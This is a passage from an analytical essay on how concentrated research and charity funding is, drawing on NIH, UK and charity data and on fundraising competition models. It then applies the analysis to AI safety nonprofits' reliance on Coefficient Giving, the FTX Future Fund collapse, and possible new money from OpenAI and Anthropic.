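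The slopes are more useful as a test of the allocation itself. When a funder divides money in the best way, xᵢ is proportional to aᵢ^(1/(1 − b)), so output, aᵢ × xᵢ^b, is proportional to funding and the slope is 1 whatever b is. The slope is also 1 on average when the funder's estimates are noisy, if the funder allows for the noise correctly. A slope below 1 means the best-funded researchers get too much, and a slope above 1 means they get too little. The test assumes that b is the same for everyone and that papers are a fair measure of value.

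With everyone included, Quebec's research funding was much too concentrated by this test. Without the outliers, funding in the natural sciences was close to the best division for producing papers, but too evenly spread for producing highly cited ones. The full data deserve more weight because the outliers include the 20 best-funded researchers in each field, who are central to a study of concentration. In health, these 20 had 27 times as much money as their colleagues and published 6 times as many papers. They had 40 times the money and published 5 times as many papers in the natural sciences, and the figures were 32 and 19 in the social sciences.

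Even so, the full slopes probably exaggerate the problem. Many of the best-funded researchers were deans or heads of department, who may have lent their names to applications while colleagues did the research, and the study divided each grant equally among the applicants. It also included the fifth of researchers who had no grants, and since zero has no logarithm, the slopes depend on the number that replaced it. Mongeon and colleagues favour smaller grants for more people but do not claim to have shown that funding causes output.

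### Diminishing returns are not enough

Aagaard and colleagues found 19 studies that compare grant size with scientific performance. In 17 of them, larger grants brought worse results, no improvement, or gains that levelled off or shrank beyond some size. The other two found a positive effect but did not check whether it weakened as grants grew. Estimates of the size at which returns start to fall range from about $250,000 for one group of American laboratories to $4.5 million for a set of mental health projects.

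These results weaken the case for concentration less than their number suggests. The argument for giving one project nine times as much as another already assumed diminishing returns, since it set b at 0.5 and returns diminish whenever b is below 1. To show that large grants are too large, a study has to find that they achieve less per dollar than small ones.

Some of the studies in the review do allow that comparison:

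- In South Africa, each additional paper from the holder of a generously funded research chair cost 22 times as much as one from a comparable researcher without a chair.
- Among Japanese researchers, funding had a Gini coefficient of 0.685 and published output one of 0.592. The two should be equal in the best division.
- The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute made some grants from its normal budget in 2009, with a median of $1.87 million, and others from economic stimulus money, with a median of $1.03 million. The two groups had about the same citation impact per million dollars.

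The first two suggest too much concentration, but an efficient funder would produce the third. The review concludes that most countries and fields have concentrated funding too much, but that grants can be too small as well as too large. That seems a fair reading of the evidence for academic science. Nearly half of that evidence comes from medicine, and most of it measures success in papers and citations.

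### The third grant

In *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*, Wahls (2018) collected evidence on the NIH, which also funds researchers very unequally. A researcher's first standard grant, worth $200,000 a year before overheads, leads to about five papers. A third grant of the same size leads to about one more. That drop corresponds to a b of roughly 0.36. At that value, a researcher three times as good should get five to six times the money.

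Wahls infers that a third grant produces about 80% less than the same money would if it went to an unfunded researcher. This holds only if the unfunded researcher is as good as the one who already has two grants. Moving the grant still raises output if the unfunded researcher is more than a fifth as productive as the grant holder, which is likely for an applicant who narrowly missed funding but not for one chosen at random.

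Wahls also reports that an additional dollar achieves the most when a researcher has about $400,000 a year, including overheads. At $200,000 or $800,000, it achieves only 25% to 40% as much. He proposes a minimum of $200,000 and a maximum of $800,000 per researcher, which would free enough money to support about 10,500 more researchers at $400,000 each.

The next dollar is most productive at $400,000, but the best grant size is larger because average output per dollar is still rising at that point. The average includes the earlier, less productive dollars. If returns rise and fall smoothly at the rate his figures imply, the average peaks at around $600,000. His limits would allow grants of that size, but the money would support fewer new researchers than he calculates.

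AI safety funders mostly support organisations, for which there is less evidence. Among institutions that received between $3 million and $440 million a year from the NIH, those with more money produced fewer papers and citations per dollar, according to a study abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?* (2018). An institution of that size contains hundreds of separate research groups, so it is a poor model for a nonprofit with one director and one plan.

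In June 2026 NIH's *Request for Information* (2026) proposed a cap on how many grants a researcher may lead at once, and cited studies of diminishing returns in support. Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* objects that these studies show only correlations and that papers are a poor measure of progress against disease. Both points are right, but the first does not obviously favour large grants, because if the NIH gives more money to better researchers, a simple comparison makes large grants look more productive than they are. The second matters more for anyone who thinks a few major successes produce most of the value of research, because a laboratory that published little but cured a disease would look like a failure in most of these studies.

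### Work with a minimum size

In the allocation model, the first dollar always achieves the most. Wahls's figures show the reverse for small grants, and some projects achieve nothing with a small grant. For example, an experiment that requires training a large AI model from scratch may produce no result with half the necessary computing budget.

Suppose a funder has $20 million to divide among equally good groups. Each group must spend $5 million on computing before it can learn anything, and the value of its work is the square root of its remaining funding in millions of dollars.

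| Groups funded | Grant to each | Total value if computing costs $5 million per group | Total value with no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | $10 million | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 3 | $6.7 million | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 4 | $5 million | 0 | 8.9 |

With no minimum, adding more groups always helps, but with one, the funder should fund only two groups, even though all of them are equally good. In general, the best grant is the fixed cost of starting the work divided by (1 − b), so it rises in proportion to that cost. Large grants to new organisations, such as Coefficient's to Resolution, could make sense for this reason even if the recipients are no better than other applicants.

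The evidence from academic science is hardly relevant to such cases. Mongeon and colleagues excluded grants from the separate foundation that funds most research infrastructure in Canada. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that the funding needed for a "critical mass" may not be very high, and several studies in their review favour teams of about five to eight people. The same may well be true for AI safety research that consists of theory, policy analysis or experiments on small models.

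Many research groups can share one computing cluster, as astronomers share a telescope, so a high fixed cost is not always a reason to fund only a few groups. The funder can make one very large grant for the cluster without reducing the number of groups or topics.

### Evidence that could show a fault

A funding system can have the right amount of inequality and still give the money to the wrong people. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, used a survey of professors at about 150 American institutions to estimate how productive each expected to be. They asked how much salary the professors would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties, reasoning that people who can do more with research money will give up more salary for it. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding.

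Even after adjusting for field and personal characteristics, a professor at the 90th percentile expected to be about 30 times as productive as one at the 10th. Bertolotti and colleagues then calculated the division of money and duties that would produce the most research within each broad field. It would raise total output by about 160% while hardly changing the inequality of funding. Professors' actual funding typically differed from this optimum by $70,000 a year, about half the average budget.

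Bertolotti and colleagues treat the gain as an upper limit because it rests on hypothetical choices and on professors' opinions of themselves. Overconfident professors would appear more talented and more underfunded than they are. A funder also could not easily capture the gain, since rank, age, gender and publication record together explained little about who had too much or too little funding. But even a much smaller gain would show that a Gini coefficient does not measure whether money is well spent, because the coefficient can be the same for the best possible allocation and for one with the recipients shuffled at random.

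To show that concentrated funding is inefficient, researchers need to know what more money would achieve at large and small recipients. The Good Science Project suggests that the NIH randomly assign proposals to two tracks, one of which favours new investigators and those with a single grant, and compare the results over time. An AI safety funder could similarly give additional money to randomly chosen large and small grantees, then ask outside experts who don't know which groups received it to judge the grantees' later work. If the additional money achieved clearly more per dollar at the small groups, the funder would have good reason to spread its grants more widely.

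With only a few dozen grantees, one round would give a very imprecise answer. A cheaper method is to ask every grantee what it would cut if its budget fell by a fifth, and have the same experts compare the proposed cuts. Grantees would have an incentive to name their most valuable work, so the funder would occasionally need to make the cut and see what they actually drop.

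## Concentration in public science and in charity

Whether AI safety funding is unusually concentrated depends on how concentrated research and charity funding usually is. The NIH publishes a record of every grant it makes, and most charities in England and Wales must report their income to a regulator each year. These records show how unevenly money is distributed among recipients, but not how much of it comes from a few funders, since the NIH is the only funder in its data.

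### Researchers funded by the NIH

Lauer and Roychowdhury (2021), in *Inequalities in the distribution of National Institutes of Health research project grant*, examined the NIH's main type of grant from 1985 to 2020. The top 1% of funded investigators received 8.3% of the money in 1995 and 10.8% in 2019. Over the same period, the share of American income going to the top 1% of the population rose from 14.3% to 18.7%, so both shares grew by about 30%.

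In 2020 the top 1% of investigators consisted of 349 people, whose median funding was $4.8 million, compared with $0.4 million for everyone else. Many of the 349 held several grants at once, and 82 held five or more. Across the whole system, the share of investigators with three or more grants rose from about 4% in 1995 to 11% in 2020.

Inequality grew from the early 1990s to 2006, a period in which Congress doubled the agency's budget, then levelled off. It rose again after budget cuts in 2013 and fell somewhat after 2017. Since inequality rose both in the period of the doubling and after the cuts, the size of the budget alone doesn't explain it.

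These figures agree fairly well with those Wahls cites, in which the top 1% of funded investigators get 11% of the dollars and the top 10% get 40%. Funding is less concentrated at the very top than it would be under a power law. In a Pareto distribution, the top 1%'s share is the square of the top 10%'s share, so 40% for the top 10% would imply 16% for the top 1%.

Older investigators, men, white people and holders of medical degrees receive more on average. To find out how much of the inequality this explains, Lauer and Roychowdhury used the Theil index, a measure that splits exactly into a part between groups and a part within them:

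T = Σ s × ln(s / p) + Σ s × T(group)

Here s is a group's share of the money, p is its share of the people, and T(group) is the inequality inside it. If women are 34% of investigators and receive 30% of the money, the first sum, which measures inequality between women and men, is only 0.004. If the two groups are instead the top 1% of investigators, with 10% of the money, and everyone else, the first sum is 0.14, about 40 times as much.

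In the real data, most of the inequality is between people in the same group, whether they are grouped by career stage, gender, race or type of degree. Giving every group the same average would therefore leave most of the inequality in place. This doesn't rule out bias, because the index covers only people who won a grant, and a group that rarely wins one is mostly missing from it.

### Universities and departments

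NIH funding is much more concentrated among organisations than among investigators. The top 10% of organisations receive about 70% of it, and the bottom half receive well under 5%. Much of this difference comes from size, since a medical school with 500 funded researchers would receive 500 times as much as a college with one, even if every researcher had the same grant. Concentration figures for AI safety organisations should therefore be compared with those for other organisations, not with the lower figures for individual researchers.

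Wahls reports that half the money goes to 2% of funded organisations, or about 40 of the 2,038 he counted in 2015. Lauer and Roychowdhury counted only 1,097 in 2020, so 40 organisations would be almost 4% of their count.

Within a single medical speciality, the same ten or so departments can receive most of the funding while the HHI stays low. Lawson McLean, Kahr and Senft (2026), in *National Institutes of Health funding to neurosurgery departments, FY2015–FY2025*, found that the ten best-funded departments received between 53.5% and 61.3% of the money each year, with no trend. The HHI ranged from 408 to 651, far below the 1,500 under which a market is conventionally considered unconcentrated.

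The top ten departments can hold a majority of funding while the HHI stays low because they divide that majority among themselves. In 2025 there were 54 funded departments, and the top ten held 56.3%. If those ten had equal shares of 5.63%, they would contribute 10 × 5.63², or 317 points. The other 44, with just under 1% each, would add 43. The total of 360 is the lowest HHI possible with that top-ten share. The observed values are higher because the leading departments have unequal shares, but they are still equivalent to about 15 to 25 departments of equal size.

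The 1,500 threshold comes from competition policy, where the concern is whether a few firms can raise prices. The top-ten share and the record of who enters the field are better evidence of whether a small department has much chance of growing, which the threshold was not designed to show.

Funding for neurosurgery departments doubled between 2015 and 2023 after adjusting for inflation, but its concentration hardly changed. Rapid growth in a field's budget does not always concentrate the money further, although rapid growth did coincide with rising funding inequality at the NIH as a whole.

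Funding for British engineering and physical science, by contrast, became more concentrated. *Funding shapes the anatomy of scientific research* (Ma, Mondragón and Latora, 2015) analysed more than 43,000 projects that the main public funder supported between 1985 and 2013. The top 8% of lead investigators received about half the money, as did the top 8% of institutions. The top 20% of institutions received over 90%. The Gini coefficient rose over the period, especially among institutions.

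The funder's own choices probably contributed to the concentration. After 2001 it made fewer and larger grants and set up large specialist centres at selected universities. Such a policy can concentrate funding even without cumulative advantage.

The British figure for investigators looks far more unequal than the American one, in which about 19% of investigators receive half of NIH money. But the British figure covers 28 years, while the American one covers a single year. Counting someone who held grants for all 28 years alongside someone who held one for three makes the distribution look more unequal than it was at any one time.

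### Charities in England and Wales

In 2005 the politician Iain Duncan Smith complained that the largest charities were taking over British charity, which he called "Tesco-isation" after the supermarket chain. *Trends in the concentration of income among charities* (Backus and Clifford, 2010) tested this claim using the accounts of general charities in England and Wales from 1995 to 2007. It excluded grantmaking trusts, places of worship, independent schools and organisations with incomes below £1,000.

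| Largest charities in each year | Share of income, 1995 | Share of income, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 33.6% | 32.2% |
| Top 1% | 62.1% | 60.3% |
| Top 10% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| Top 5 | 10.7% | 7.5% |
| Top 100 | 40.1% | 34.3% |
| Top 1,000 | 69.2% | 62.6% |

Groups defined as a percentage of all charities kept nearly the same share, while groups with a fixed number of charities lost share. The difference arises because the number of charities grew by 45%. The top 1% contained 574 charities in 1995 and about 830 in 2007, so it kept its share partly by gaining members. The difference is clearest among international charities. Their number nearly tripled, mostly because small charities entered the field, and the share of the top 1% rose substantially while the share of the five largest fell by 15 percentage points.

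Income was therefore extremely unequal, but the largest charities' share of it was not growing, and no single charity was dominant. The largest had an income of £482 million in 2007, or 1.9% of the total, so the HHI for the whole sector was at most 188.

Income was more concentrated in narrower fields. In 1995, the five largest research charities received over 66% of their field's income, compared with about 12% for the five largest religious charities. Concentration tended to fall most by 2007 in the fields where it had been highest in 1995.

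Clifford and Backus (2010), in *Are big charities becoming increasingly dominant?*, followed about 41,700 charities that existed in both 1998 and 2007. Among those that started with more than £50,000, median growth rose with initial size. Mean growth followed the opposite pattern and was highest among small charities.

The mean and median differ because a few small charities grew enormously. If nine out of ten small charities shrank by a tenth and the other grew twentyfold, they would grow nearly threefold on average, even though the typical one shrank. Small charities were riskier than large ones but had a better chance of multiplying their income.

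Including charities that closed would probably strengthen the finding that the typical large charity did better, since small charities are more likely to close. The pattern varied by field. Among social service charities, median growth rose with size only up to an income of about £500,000, and the largest typically grew no faster than mid-sized ones. Among playgroups and nurseries, smaller organisations typically grew faster.

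Large charities could grow faster without the top shares rising because new charities also took part of the income. Charities registered since 1995 had 35% of the income by 2007. This figure somewhat overstates the role of newcomers, because some existing charities re-registered under a new legal form and the researchers could not identify all of them.

### Fixed thresholds and selected samples

Clifford found that the median British charity's income, adjusted for inflation, fell in each of the six years after the 2008 financial crisis. Claims that the biggest charities were gaining at the expense of the rest became common again in those years, but some of the evidence for them was weak.

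NPC's *Giving up?* reported that charities with incomes over £10 million had increased their share of the sector's income from 55.9% in 2010 to 58.4%. The number of these charities had also risen, from 883 to 1,005. If the additional 122 had only £10 million each, they would account for 2 points of that 2.5-point increase. Ainsworth (2018), in *Are big charities really growing faster than smaller ones*, pointed out that inflation distorts such comparisons. A charity whose income only keeps up with prices eventually crosses a fixed threshold, and all its income then counts towards the top group.

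The evidence of rising concentration is stronger in the United States. *Slowing Growth among Public Charities* adjusted for inflation and found that the largest fundraising charities took a growing share of donations over twenty years.

Recent American figures also suggest a widening gap between large and small nonprofits. According to The NonProfit Times' *Data Shows Widening Split Between Large And Small NPOs*, revenue in 2025 grew by about 11.7% at organisations with at least $10 million and about 2% at medium-sized ones, but fell by about 6.4% at those with up to $1 million. Large organisations received 84.5% of their revenue from major gifts, compared with 51.7% for small ones. Gifts of $1,000 or more grew, while smaller gifts declined.

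The figures come from 7,500 organisations in the database of Blackbaud, which sells fundraising software. They raised $66 billion in total, an average of $8.8 million each, so they are not typical nonprofits, and the smallest and newest organisations are probably underrepresented. The gap in growth between large and small organisations would also be partly artificial if Blackbaud sorted them by their revenue at the end of the year. An organisation that grew from $9 million to $11 million would then count as large and raise the large group's growth rate. One that shrank from $1.2 million to $0.9 million would count as small and lower the small group's rate. One year of growth rates from such a sample is weak evidence about the whole sector.

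### The ordinary range

Ordinary levels of concentration depend mainly on whether the units are people or organisations, and on how narrowly the field is drawn.

| Field | Units | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, mid-2010s | Investigators | Top 10% have 40% |
| NIH, 2020 | Organisations | Top 10% have about 70% |
| NIH neurosurgery, 2025 | Departments | Top 19% have 56% |
| UK engineering, 1985–2013 | Institutions | Top 20% have over 90% |
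| England and Wales, 2007 | Charities | Top 10% have 88% |

Across a broad field, the largest tenth of organisations usually holds about 70% to 90% of the money. An 80% share for the largest tenth of AI safety organisations would therefore be typical, and a 50% share would be unusually even. Funding is more evenly spread among neurosurgery departments, partly because they all do similar work and each belongs to a medical school large enough to have one.

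The HHI varies too widely among local nonprofit sectors to have a normal range. New York had 2,792 arts nonprofits in 2010, and the largest tenth did 90% of the spending, yet the HHI was only 774. St Louis had 31 environmental nonprofits, one of which did 80% of the spending, and the HHI was 6,354.

Dividing the unaffiliated nonprofits of the 20 largest American metropolitan areas into 25 fields gives 500 local groups. In 53% of these groups, the Gini coefficient was above 0.75 but the HHI was below 2,500, the level above which American merger guidelines then called a market highly concentrated. In another 21%, both measures were above those levels. Small fields with one very large organisation are therefore not rare, even though the HHI for a whole country's charities is tiny.

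### The same names at the top

The group of organisations at the top changes slowly. The Financial Times' *The rise of the mega-charity that may never die* (2017) reported that 94 of Britain's 100 largest charities had also been in the top 100 a year earlier. The top ten were the same organisations in a different order, and the top three had been the same for 13 years.

If six charities left such a list for good every year, fewer than a quarter of the original hundred would remain after 25 years. Real lists seem to change less. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Big nonprofits capture increasing share of charitable dollar* found that more than 220 of the 400 American charities on its 1991 list were still there in the 25th edition. The two lists cover different countries and aren't strictly comparable, but one likely reason for the difference is that charities near the bottom drop out one year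 and return the next, while those near the top stay.

NIH funding for neurosurgery departments shows a similar pattern. On average, 93.2% of the departments that had funding in one year also had it the next. Of the 87 institutions that ever received funding, 73 had their first grant by 2010, and only seven received their first between 2015 and 2021. The five departments that lost funding in 2025 had each been down to a single small grant. The ten departments that received the most over the whole period received 54% of the money in 2025, close to the 56% that went to that year's ten largest recipients.

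The University of Florida ranked fifth in that group over the period but second in 2025, behind the University of California, San Francisco. Yale received only $4 million that year.

In British engineering, Ma and colleagues identified a "rich core" of institutions that had many research partners and worked especially often with one another. Imperial College and Oxford belonged to it in every year of the study. The core shrank from more than a quarter of institutions to between 4% and 8%, and the links within it became denser. Wahls quotes research finding that individual NIH investigators who start in the top funding ranks also tend to stay there.

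Staying at the top is thus as common as inequality. It may reflect merit rather than cumulative advantage, but either way a newcomer can rarely expect to replace an established leader within a few years, even when the field's total budget is growing quickly.

### What competition between charities does

Economists dispute that donors are better off with more charities to choose from, because charities spend donors' money competing for donors.

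Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in 1982 that new charities enter and spend more on fundraising until the last one to enter spends nearly everything it raises on fundraising. As a simplified example of how this competition can be wasteful, suppose that donors give a fixed $100 million and each of n charities receives a share equal to its share of total fundraising spending.

1. A charity that spends f, while its rivals together spend R, raises 100 × f / (f + R) million dollars.
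2. It increases its spending until another dollar of fundraising brings in exactly one more dollar, which happens when 100 × R / (f + R)² = 1.
3. If all the charities are alike, R is (n − 1) × f, and each therefore spends 100 × (n − 1) / n² million dollars.

| Charities | Each spends on fundraising | All spend together | Left for charitable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 million | $50 million | $50 million |
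| 4 | $18.8 million | $75 million | $25 million |
| 5 | $16 million | $80 million | $20 million |
| 10 | $9 million | $90 million | $10 million |

Each new charity leads the others to spend less on fundraising, but the total spent still rises. The charities would do better if they agreed to limit this spending, and Rose-Ackerman proposed requiring them to cooperate. In Britain, members of the Disasters Emergency Committee already choose to raise money through joint appeals.

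Gani Aldashev and Thierry Verdier reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion in 2010 with a model of development charities that divide their effort between raising money and running projects. Marc Bilodeau and Al Slivinski had reached the opposite conclusion in 1997. In their model, when donors provide too little of something that benefits everyone, rival charities attract more contributions than a monopoly would. Backus and Clifford describe a study of American charities that found some support for both views. Charities facing more competition spent more on fundraising but less on administration, and the saving on administration was larger than the increase in fundraising.

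How much fundraising is wasted depends on whether it brings in new money or only moves money between charities. Gayle and Harrison (2026) estimated this in *Competition and Nonprofit's Strategic Responses*, using the tax returns of American charities between 1989 and 2003. In most fields, 73% to 81% of the extra donations a charity gained from more fundraising would not otherwise have gone to any of its rivals. Another 13% to 16% came from charities in the same field, and the rest came from charities in other fields. The contest above assumes that every dollar comes from a rival, so it greatly overstates the waste.

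Gayle and Harrison then used their model to simulate one randomly chosen charity leaving each local market. In education, the remaining charities increased their fundraising spending by about 13% on average. Charities in other fields increased theirs by much less. Total fundraising spending still fell, because the increases did not make up for what the departed charity had spent. The same pattern appears in the contest, where going from five charities to four increases each one's spending by 17% and lowers the total by 6%.

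They also estimated that charities spent 23% more on fundraising than they would have if charities in the same field had coordinated, and 27% more than if all charities in the area had. These estimates come from a model in which every charity tries to maximise what it raises after costs, not from observing charities that closed or cooperated. The tax data also combine private donations with government grants.

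Closing a charity saves money on fundraising, but donors and beneficiaries lose whatever it did that other charities do not, so the saving alone does not show that they are better off. In research the loss could be large, because a second group may check the first group's results or try an approach the first has rejected.

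## Dependence on one large funder in AI safety

Many AI safety nonprofits are more vulnerable to losing a single funder than a charity with thousands of donors is, because Coefficient Giving gives more than all the other funders in Manifund's table combined.

### Monopsony and dominance

A monopsony is a market with only one buyer. The textbook example is a town with one employer. Suppose the employer can hire ten people at $100,000 a year, but would have to offer $110,000 to attract an eleventh and then pay everyone the same. Hiring the eleventh person would cost $210,000 a year, which is the $110,000 salary plus a $10,000 raise for each of the other ten. The employer will stop at ten unless the extra work is worth that much, so it hires fewer people at lower pay than competing employers would.

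A dominant funder is so large that many of its grantees could not replace its money, even though other funders exist. Its power lies mainly in choosing which work goes ahead. It has less reason than a monopsonist (a sole buyer) to hold pay down, because it wants the research done and has nothing to sell. For example, Coefficient Giving has encouraged grantees to plan for higher salaries and more computing power.

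Whether a grantee could replace its grant depends on how much other funders give. Coefficient's $160 million for Resolution is slightly more than the total of about $157 million that the other funders in Manifund's table gave in 2025.

An organization with several funders can still depend on one of them. FAR.AI raised at least $30 million in 2025 from five principal supporters, but Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026) lists a single Coefficient grant of $28.7 million in September of that year. If the total includes that grant and is not far above $30 million, Coefficient supplied nearly all of it.

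### Shares in 2025 and 2026

Manifund's figures of 1 November 2026 follow, in millions of dollars. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
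| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |
| HHI | 5,400 | 3,300 |

The 2025 funding supply was as concentrated as one split equally among 1.9 funders, and the 2026 supply as one split equally among three, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared percentage shares. Coefficient's giving more than doubles between the two years, but its share falls because the other funders expect to give over five times as much as they did in 2025.

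Much of that increase is a guess, because the OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its AI safety grants by 1 November. Without its $250 million, Coefficient's share of 2026 giving would be 62% and the HHI about 4,200. If Longview gave $350 million instead of $200 million, Coefficient's share would be 50% and the HHI about 3,000. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but that money seems never to have arrived.

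The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving adds $324 million from a fund for AI to $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks, some of which may have little to do with AI. It also leaves out any grants that Coefficient has not made public. Coefficient put its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million. Using that figure would lower its share to 69% and the HHI to about 5,000.

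The table probably doesn't overstate Coefficient's AI giving in 2026. Manifund's profile of Coefficient describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general, which would make the table's AI share too high. But Coefficient puts its AI work alone at "over $1 billion" and counts biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far that year.

Overlaps between funders matter less. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a small fund that makes quick grants, gave $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025, which is nearly a third of Manifund's giving but 0.3% of the total. About 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money went to AI that year, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Excluding its non-AI grants raises Coefficient's share by less than a percentage point.

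A wider count of funders could change the result more. Manifund's database of grants includes over 800 funders since 2007, compared with 13 in the table. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave $9–15 billion to climate work in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety. Coefficient's $168 million for 2024 would be 22% to 37% of that total, although its figure may omit some of its grants for policy work. Coefficient is clearly the largest funder, but whether it provides most of the funding depends on which funders are counted.

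### Whose money it is

The 2026 concentration figures are slightly higher when counted by donor instead of by grantmaker, because Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn both fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by Coefficient's staff, projected about $1 billion for AI in 2026 from Good Ventures alone, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Counting Moskovitz's $29 million under the couple instead of the fund brings their share of the total to 56% and raises the HHI to about 3,500.

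Moskovitz also promised about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform through which several donors fund projects together. BlueDot Impact, which the table lists as a funder, received a three-year, $25.6 million grant from Coefficient. These commitments don't change the totals much, but they mean that an applicant who turns from Coefficient to another funder in the table may still be asking for the same couple's money.

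For 2025, the correction instead lowers Tuna and Moskovitz's share. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names Tallinn as the only donor, so none of that money was Moskovitz's. About a fifth of the money Coefficient Giving directed that year, across all causes, came from donors other than Good Ventures. If the same was true of its AI grants, Tuna and Moskovitz supplied 58% of the 2025 total rather than 72%. The true figure could be higher or lower, since nobody has published the split for AI alone.

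### Companies and governments

Around 2023, the safety teams of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture together probably cost about $32 million a year, less than Coefficient gave to AI safety. Those companies have since grown much larger. If AI companies spent $1 billion on safety in 2026, counting that money would reduce Coefficient's share from 54% to 35%. Anthropic alone would match Coefficient if it spent about 1.5% of its revenue on safety, based on its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

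The public programmes with known budgets are too small to have the same effect. NVIDIA's computing power for British researchers is worth $50 million a year if spread evenly over the five years, and adding it lowers Coefficient's share by about one percentage point. Some of the money for the British government's £27 million Alignment Project comes from philanthropies already in the table. A full count would also have to include the cost of the researchers whom government institutes employ.

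### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Total spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. In 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) gave about $46 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million. By 2025, Coefficient was giving nearly twelve times as much as the fund. Differences in what counts as AI safety may explain part of this widening gap, but not most of it.

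For a few months in 2022, the field had another very large funder, the FTX Future Fund, which was financed by wealth from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund began in February and had given about $32 million to AI safety projects by August. At that pace, it would have given the field more in a year than Open Philanthropy did in 2023. The fund closed after FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

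Because of the bankruptcy, grantees lost the money they were expecting, and many also had to return donations made after 11 August. A nonprofit that had hired people with such a grant could owe money it had already spent. Grantees that depend on one funder face this extra risk when the funder's wealth turns out to be someone else's, and they can do little to detect it in advance.

AI safety research continued after the collapse, partly because Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund were still giving. The episode is therefore only a mild test of how the field would cope with losing Coefficient. To replace Coefficient's 2025 grants, the other funders in Manifund's table would have had to give 3.6 times as much as they did. On the 2026 estimates, they would have to give 2.2 times as much.

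A dominant funder can also cause trouble by changing its priorities, even without a scandal or loss of wealth. Around 2024, Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work, and groups doing that work could then apply for only perhaps a quarter of the philanthropic money in the field. Other funders responded but did not fill the gap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave over $19 million in its 2024 round, after planning for $5–15 million, but those groups still seem to have faced a funding standard 1.5 to 3 times as high as before.

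### Money from OpenAI and Anthropic

The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $220 billion, so it could in principle become a much larger funder than Coefficient. Its AI resilience programme covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of the programme's grants. Not all of that will be AI safety funding in the usual sense, and nonprofits cannot apply for it.

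The foundation also funds other purposes. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits that provide local services, art or journalism and want to explore how AI could help them. Such grants do not help a safety laboratory that has lost its main funder.

Anthropic's founders, employees and sympathetic investors may have pledged or intend to give as much as $100–200 billion across all causes. The founders' pledges are not legally binding. Stan reported in September 2026 that the next wave of money could reach $40 billion a year and depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), an interview, has the same sum in its title. Chen noted that Anthropic had gone public by late November.

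New donors would not necessarily make the supply of money less concentrated. Suppose 5% of the $40 billion, or $2 billion a year, goes to AI safety on top of Manifund's figures for 2026.

| Where the extra $2 billion goes | Coefficient's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| All through Coefficient | 78% | 6,200 |
| Half through Coefficient, half through two new funders | 52% | 3,100 |
| All through four new funders of equal size | 26% | 1,400 |

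*We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announced a public database of projects seeking money, predicted that established funders would receive much of the new money. Donors with little time have good reason to give through a funder with a long record. If most do, the HHI by grantmaker will rise even as the number of donors grows.

Even four new funders might fail at the same time. Chen asked how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude and thought the true figure was higher. The OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund account for 71% of expected giving in 2026. A crash would directly hurt the OpenAI Foundation and probably hurt the main donors behind the other two. Foundations that hold Anthropic shares would add to the same risk.

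Using money from an AI company's shares to pay for research that might embarrass the company also creates a conflict of interest. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient invests in some AI businesses, but by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no stake in companies its policy grants might affect.

### One funder twice the size, or two

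Suppose that new donors could either double Coefficient or create a second funder just like it. The total would be the same, so the choice isolates the effect of concentration. The case for a second funder rests on five claims:

1. Grantees depend on one organisation, and sometimes on the judgement of one member of its staff. If it refuses to renew a grant, nobody else can become the main funder.
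2. Everyone has blind spots, and people in separate organisations are more likely to correct one another's than colleagues in the same office.
3. A single funder's scandal or loss of wealth would damage the whole field, as the FTX collapse showed on a smaller scale.
4. No organisation is good at every size of grant. A $100,000 grant to a new group needs a fast decision, while a $100 million grant needs a long investigation.
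5. A dominant funder decides which causes and groups anyone evaluates at all, and smaller funders tend to follow it.

People who advise rich donors or manage smaller funds stand to benefit if others accept this argument. Its most detailed version comes from someone who does both and asks readers to discount it for that reason. Readers can still check each claim separately, so this conflict of interest is not a reason to reject the argument.

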